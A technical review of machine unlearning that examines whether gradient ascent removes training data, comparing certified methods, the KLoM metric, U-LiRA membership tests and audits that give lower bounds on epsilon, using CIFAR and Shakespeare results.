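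Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the ratio of the largest curvature to μ, times a logarithm of the required accuracy. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, so it takes longer steps in flat directions. Doikov and Koloskova prove that a version of it needs only that logarithm plus a term that gets smaller as the forget set does. If the ratio is 10,000 and the logarithm is 7, gradient descent needs roughly 70,000 steps and Newton's method about ten, ignoring constants. Each Newton step takes more computation, and the paper reports no experiments.

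The model's owner can also shape the noise to fit the data, adding less in directions where the retained inputs are large and a change in the weights would alter predictions most. For a model with 100 weights and 10,000 retained examples, noise with s = 1 then changes a typical score by only 0.1. The owner must measure Δ in units rescaled in the same way, so this doesn't help if the two models differ mainly in those sensitive directions.

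### Whether any certificate covers ascent

None of these certificates covers repeated ascent on the forget set. None of the eight first-order certified methods listed in *Descend or Rewind?* uses it. Koloskova and colleagues state that fine-tuning on the retain set, with or without ascent on the forget set, gives no certificate by itself. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* certifies a method that uses gradients on the forget set, but its proof does not cover plain ascent.

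A certificate can cover a single ascent step in one narrow case. At the exact minimum of a strongly convex loss, the forget-set and retain-set gradients cancel, so the first step of descent-to-delete is also an ascent step on the forget set, with step size η|F|/|R|. The descent-to-delete certificate for K = 1 therefore applies to that ascent step. The table shows both methods starting from the one-weight model's minimum of 2, with a target of 1. The learning rate for descent is 0.1, and the matching step size for ascent is 0.05.

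| Steps | Descent on the retain set | Ascent on the forgotten 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1.12 | −1.31 |

Gradient ascent gets close to the target sooner than descent, but then passes it. Descent slows down as it approaches the target, and the descent-to-delete proof relies on this.

An owner could also certify any amount of ascent, on any network, by shortening the final weight vector to length C₀ and adding noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7C₀ to each weight. No two models of that length are more than 2C₀ apart, so the guarantee holds at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 whether or not the owner ran the ascent.

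## Tests of ascent against retrained models

No certificate covers gradient ascent on a deep network, so it has to be tested by comparing the models it produces with retrained ones. The better tests train many models of each kind and compare their outputs.

### Computing KLoM

KLoM, the KL divergence of margins, is a measure that Georgiev and colleagues introduced in 2024. The margin here is how far the correct label's score leads the scores of the other classes. They calculate KLoM as follows:

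1. Train 100 models on the retain set alone.
2. Train another 100 on the full dataset and apply the unlearning method to each.
3. Pick an image and record its margin under all 200 models.
4. Sort the margins into 20 bins, and find the share of retrained models, p, and of unlearned models, q, in each bin.
5. Add up p ln(p/q) over the bins.

They repeat the last three steps for images in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set that no model trained on. For each set they report the 95th percentile score, which only the worst 5% of images exceed. They give empty bins a share of 0.00001, which avoids division by zero and caps the score at about 12.

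Suppose 80 of the retrained models fall in one bin and 20 in the next. KLoM is 0.19 if the unlearned models split evenly between those two bins, and 11 if they all fall in a third bin.

KLoM is asymmetric and can be low for a method that occasionally fails badly. If one unlearned model in ten collapses and the other nine match the retrained models, KLoM is only about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 if one retrained model in ten gives a margin that no unlearned model gives.

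With only 100 models of each kind, some of the score is also noise. A bin with one retrained model and no unlearned ones adds 0.07 to the score, even if the underlying distributions are identical. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues scored original models, with no unlearning, against retrained ones on MNIST. The 95th percentile on validation images was 2.90 after removing 0.2% of the data and 1.71 after removing 10%. Removing more data should raise the score, so these scores probably contain substantial error. The fairest reference is the score of a second group of retrained models, and Georgiev and colleagues include full retraining among the methods they compare.

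### Results on CIFAR-10

Georgiev and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and tested nine forget sets. Three were random, and six were groups of related images, such as dogs facing the same way. For each forget set, they tried ascent with three learning rates and five training lengths, and reported the best KLoM for a given amount of computation.

This procedure favours ascent, because a model's owner could not choose the settings that way. Even so, existing gradient-based methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. The original model already behaves much like a retrained one on validation images, so a method that damages those predictions can easily lose more there than it gains on the forget set.

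A good solution existed near the original model. Georgiev and colleagues fine-tuned the original to match outputs from retrained models and got close to the retrained distribution with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Training a new model on the retain set took more than 60% of the computation of full retraining to do as well on the forget set. Ascent started from the same weights as the fine-tuning, so the starting point can't explain its failure.

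Mavrothalassitis and colleagues ran a similar study in 2025, with plain ascent and with a version that adds descent steps on the retain set after the ascent steps in each epoch. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. The results varied with the forget set:

- For highly influential images, no run of either method showed any sign of unlearning.
- For random images, some ascent runs improved KLoM on the forget set but significantly damaged the model elsewhere.
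- For one group of related images, some descent-ascent runs improved KLoM on the forget set without breaking the model. This took about 25% of the computation of retraining, to forget 0.2% of the data.

The last result is a real success, though an expensive one for 100 images.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the failures to the statistical relationship between the forget and retain sets, but their experiments only partly support this. They selected the related images using an influence matrix, which records how strongly each training image affects the predictions on the others. Images chosen this way are related to the retain set, but they also affect the model more, so the original model starts further from the retrained ones. In addition, the clearest success was on a related group, not a random one. An experiment that varied the relationship while holding influence fixed would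 separate the two explanations.

Georgiev and colleagues found the same pattern in linear regression, where the target is known. They fitted 400 weights to 100 random data points and then forgot five of those points. Descent-ascent at first moved quickly towards the retrained weights, then diverged. The early progress was fast because more than 99.99% of the required change lay in directions that the retained points do not constrain. Ascent on the forgotten points moves the weights in those directions directly, whereas descent on the retain set does so only through the penalty on large weights. Because this problem is convex, an owner could stop in time by watching the gradient on the retain set.

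### Choosing settings after seeing the score

In the 2025 study, some ascent runs with only ten random images to forget appeared to succeed, reaching a good KLoM on the forget set without breaking the model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this success an illusion because it depended on knowing the right learning rate and when to stop. They could identify the good runs only by comparing them with 100 retrained models, which a model's owner would not have.

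Small forget sets make this kind of success more likely. Images need different amounts of ascent, so one run is more likely to suit all of ten images than all of a hundred. If each run had an independent 50% chance of suiting each image, it would suit all ten about once in 1,000 runs and all hundred about once in 10³⁰ runs.

An owner could instead tune the method on a practice forget set and reuse the settings. But Georgiev and colleagues found that most unlearning methods are highly sensitive to the choice of forget set, so they searched for settings separately for each one. For their own method, datamodel matching, they fixed the learning rate and related settings after an initial search and used them for every forget set. A fair test of ascent would do the same and also fix the stopping rule in advance.

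Mavrothalassitis and colleagues recommend checking how much the result changes with a slightly different step size or stopping time. They also recommend measuring how far the original model is from the retrained ones before unlearning, to rule out datasets like MNIST where the two hardly differ.

### Membership tests that average over examples

Many unlearning papers use membership inference instead of KLoM, and a simple attack can miss large errors on individual examples. Suppose a retrained model would give an ordinary photo's label a probability of 95% and a mislabelled photo's label 27%. An unlearned model that swaps these two probabilities has the same set of confidences as the retrained model, so an attack that applies one threshold to all the images cannot tell the two models apart. An attack that compares each photo's confidence with the value expected for that photo after retraining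 can detect the swap.

In 2024 Hayes and colleagues adapted the LiRA attack to unlearning as U-LiRA, which makes a separate comparison for each example. Georgiev and colleagues credit them with observing that comparing each example separately makes an evaluation far more stringent.

Average accuracy can be misleadingly low even for a strong attack. If an attacker can identify ten of 1,000 forgotten people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, the overall accuracy is 50.5%, although those ten have no protection.

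Georgiev and colleagues illustrate a further weakness of U-LiRA with a model that gives every image the same margin. The attacker compares that margin with those of models that unlearned the image and models that trained on it. The margin always matches the first group, so the attacker labels every image "unlearned". This is right for all the forgotten images and wrong for all the unseen ones, so the attacker's accuracy is 50%, which looks like perfect unlearning.

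Gradient ascent can pass U-LiRA in much the same way. Georgiev and colleagues used it to forget 200 images from one CIFAR-10 class. They brought U-LiRA's accuracy close to 50% by raising the learning rate above its best value, but validation accuracy fell by 20%. KLoM would detect this damage because it compares the unlearned model with retrained ones.

### From guesses to a lower bound on epsilon

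In July 2026, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used membership guesses to test how large epsilon must be. Their auditor runs the whole procedure repeatedly:

1. Set aside some candidate images and choose half of them at random.
2. Train a model on the retain set plus the chosen half, then unlearn that half.
3. From the unlearned model's confidence on each candidate, guess which ones it had trained on.
4. Count the correct guesses.

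A retrained model has seen none of the candidates, so it contains no information about which half was chosen. If unlearning were perfect, the auditor's guesses would be right half the time on average. To guess well, the auditor first does 50 practice runs, which serve as the shadow models for an attack like LiRA.

The link to epsilon is easiest to see with six candidate batches, three of which the auditor chooses. There are 20 ways to choose them, so a random guess gets all six right 5% of the time. Suppose the method satisfies the definition of certified unlearning with δ = 0. Any two choices then lead to unlearned models that are each within ε of the same retrained model, and so within 2ε of each other. This gives

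P(all six right) ≤ e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

At ε = 1 the limit is 28%. If the auditor is right much more often than that, ε must be larger than 1. Sarmasarkar and colleagues extend this to partly correct guesses and report the largest value of ε that the data rule out with 95% confidence.

On CIFAR-100, the audit used 4,500 individual images as candidates. The auditor guessed on the 3,000 it was most confident about and abstained on the rest, and the number of correct guesses was averaged over ten runs. Abstaining helps because many near-random guesses would otherwise hide a few exposed images in the average.

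### Results for ascent

The table gives the lower bounds on ε. In the random split, the candidates are a random tenth of the training images. In the class-separated split, they come almost entirely from classes that the retain set lacks. The text data are Shakespeare's plays, and the candidates are passages spoken by 33 of 300 characters.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, class-separated | Shakespeare |
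|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Interleaved ascent and descent | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.4 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The audit's appendix reports almost the same bounds for ascent on CIFAR-100, 79.8 and 86.2. They rise to 90.1 and 91.8 with 2,000 guesses instead of 3,000.

If we work backwards through the formula, an ε of 79.5 corresponds to about 66% of the 3,000 guesses being right. This ε allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^79.5. That factor is so large because the definition covers the entire forget set at once, so thousands of small leaks add up. The leak for a typical image is much smaller, but some images leak more. With only the 200 most confident guesses, the reported bound implies that about 86% were right.

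Groups of images were far more exposed. Sarmasarkar and colleagues put the candidates into 45 batches of 100 and guessed on 40 of the batches, and the bound for ascent was 13.3. That is the highest value the formula can give for this design, so the auditor must have classified all 40 batches correctly in all ten runs.

This is hard to detect from the model's accuracy on the forgotten images. In the random split, that accuracy ended at 59%, compared with 54% on test images. In the class-separated split, it was below 3%, yet the auditor could still tell which images the model had trained on.

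Ascent may have contributed little to the CIFAR-100 results. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran two epochs of ascent at a learning rate of 0.001, then 48 epochs of fine-tuning at rates of up to 0.1. The bounds are nearly the same as for fine-tuning alone. This is evidence that a little ascent adds almost nothing, but the experiment did not test stronger ascent.

On Shakespeare, the bound fell from 16.1 to 0.17 when ascent ran at half the learning rate of the fine-tuning that followed. For the interleaved method, combining more weight on the ascent term with more epochs of ascent reduced the bound from 13.15 to 0.17. Here ascent clearly hid which passages the model had trained on. Accuracy changed little in nearly every setting, so general damage to the model is not an obvious explanation. Some trace remained, since a bound of 0.17 still implies that about 56% of the guesses were right.

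The interleaved method's bound differed greatly between the two CIFAR-100 splits. In the class-separated split, it was 0 when an ascent step followed every descent step and 66 when one followed every four. In the random split, it was about 100 in both cases. This fits the theory that ascent works less well when forgotten and retained data are related. The class-separated split may also be an easier target, because a model retrained without the missing classes would not recognise them either.

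The Hessian-based method has a certificate for convex losses, but the network's loss is not convex, so the certificate does not apply. The method's bound of 142.5 is the highest in the table, even though the other methods claim no guarantee.

### Allowing for a positive delta

The published bounds assume δ = 0, but certificates based on Gaussian noise need a positive δ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues extend their formula to positive δ, but the extended version becomes useless with thousands of candidates, even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

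For ascent on CIFAR-100, a simpler argument avoids the problem. The auditor averaged about 1,985 correct guesses out of 3,000, so at least one of the ten runs must have reached that score. Guesses based on a retrained model would reach it with a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰, because such a model contains no information about the choice. Under a guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an unlearned model would reach it at most about once in 100,000 runs, so the chance of seeing it in ten runs would be at most about one in 10,000. The result therefore rules out any ordinary certificate for this procedure, not just one with δ = 0.

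The auditor knows the initial weights and the order of the training data, which are the same in every run. Certified methods must withstand an attacker with this knowledge under the definition the audit uses. But an outsider attacking a real model would usually lack it, and random variation in the initial weights and data order might hide some of what the auditor detected.

### Why certified methods score near zero

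The audit found bounds near zero for noisy fine-tuning with clipped weights and very small ones for rewind-to-delete. The sharp separation that Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe between certified and heuristic methods is partly due to the test, because they audited the certified methods with six batches of 750 images instead of 4,500 single images. Noise makes single images too hard to distinguish, so they used a stronger attack that has to be trained on every possible choice, which is feasible only for a few batches.

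With six batches and 100 runs, an auditor who guessed everything correctly every time could establish only that ε is at least 3.2. No result from this design could approach 79.5. Ascent itself scores far lower with large batches:

| Images per batch | Number of batches | Highest bound reported for ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 450 | 65.2 |
| 100 | 45 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 9 | 1.3 |

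The certified methods still look better than ascent, since even the stronger attack had almost no success against noisy fine-tuning. But the bound was also zero for a version of that method certified only at ε = 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. Either the method removes the data's influence much better than its proof guarantees, or the audit is too weak to detect what remains.

The certificate for rewind-to-delete requires gradient descent on the full dataset, and its noise grows exponentially with training length, so Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained for only 40 steps. The resulting model had an accuracy of about 4% on CIFAR-100, where random guessing gives 1%. A model that has learned so little has little to leak, so its low bound is weak evidence that rewinding would work on a useful model.

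Adding noise can produce a low bound by destroying what the model knows. For the Hessian-based method, Sarmasarkar and colleagues varied the noise added to each weight:

| Noise per weight | Lower bound on ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 51% |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 19% |

This result is consistent with the definition, which allows comparison with any procedure that uses only the retain set, including one that produces a bad model. A method that replaced every model with the same useless one would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. The auditor also never compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so it has the same limitation as U-LiRA. A low bound needs to be read alongside accuracy or a measure such as KLoM.

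To see how much the auditor misses, Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested two certified methods on simple convex problems, using an attack that examines the weights directly. For methods certified at ε = 5, the attack gave lower bounds on ε of 0.29 for one and 1.45 for the other. At ε = 100, the bounds were 2.3 and 10.2, and 10.2 was the highest bound obtainable with 200,000 test models.
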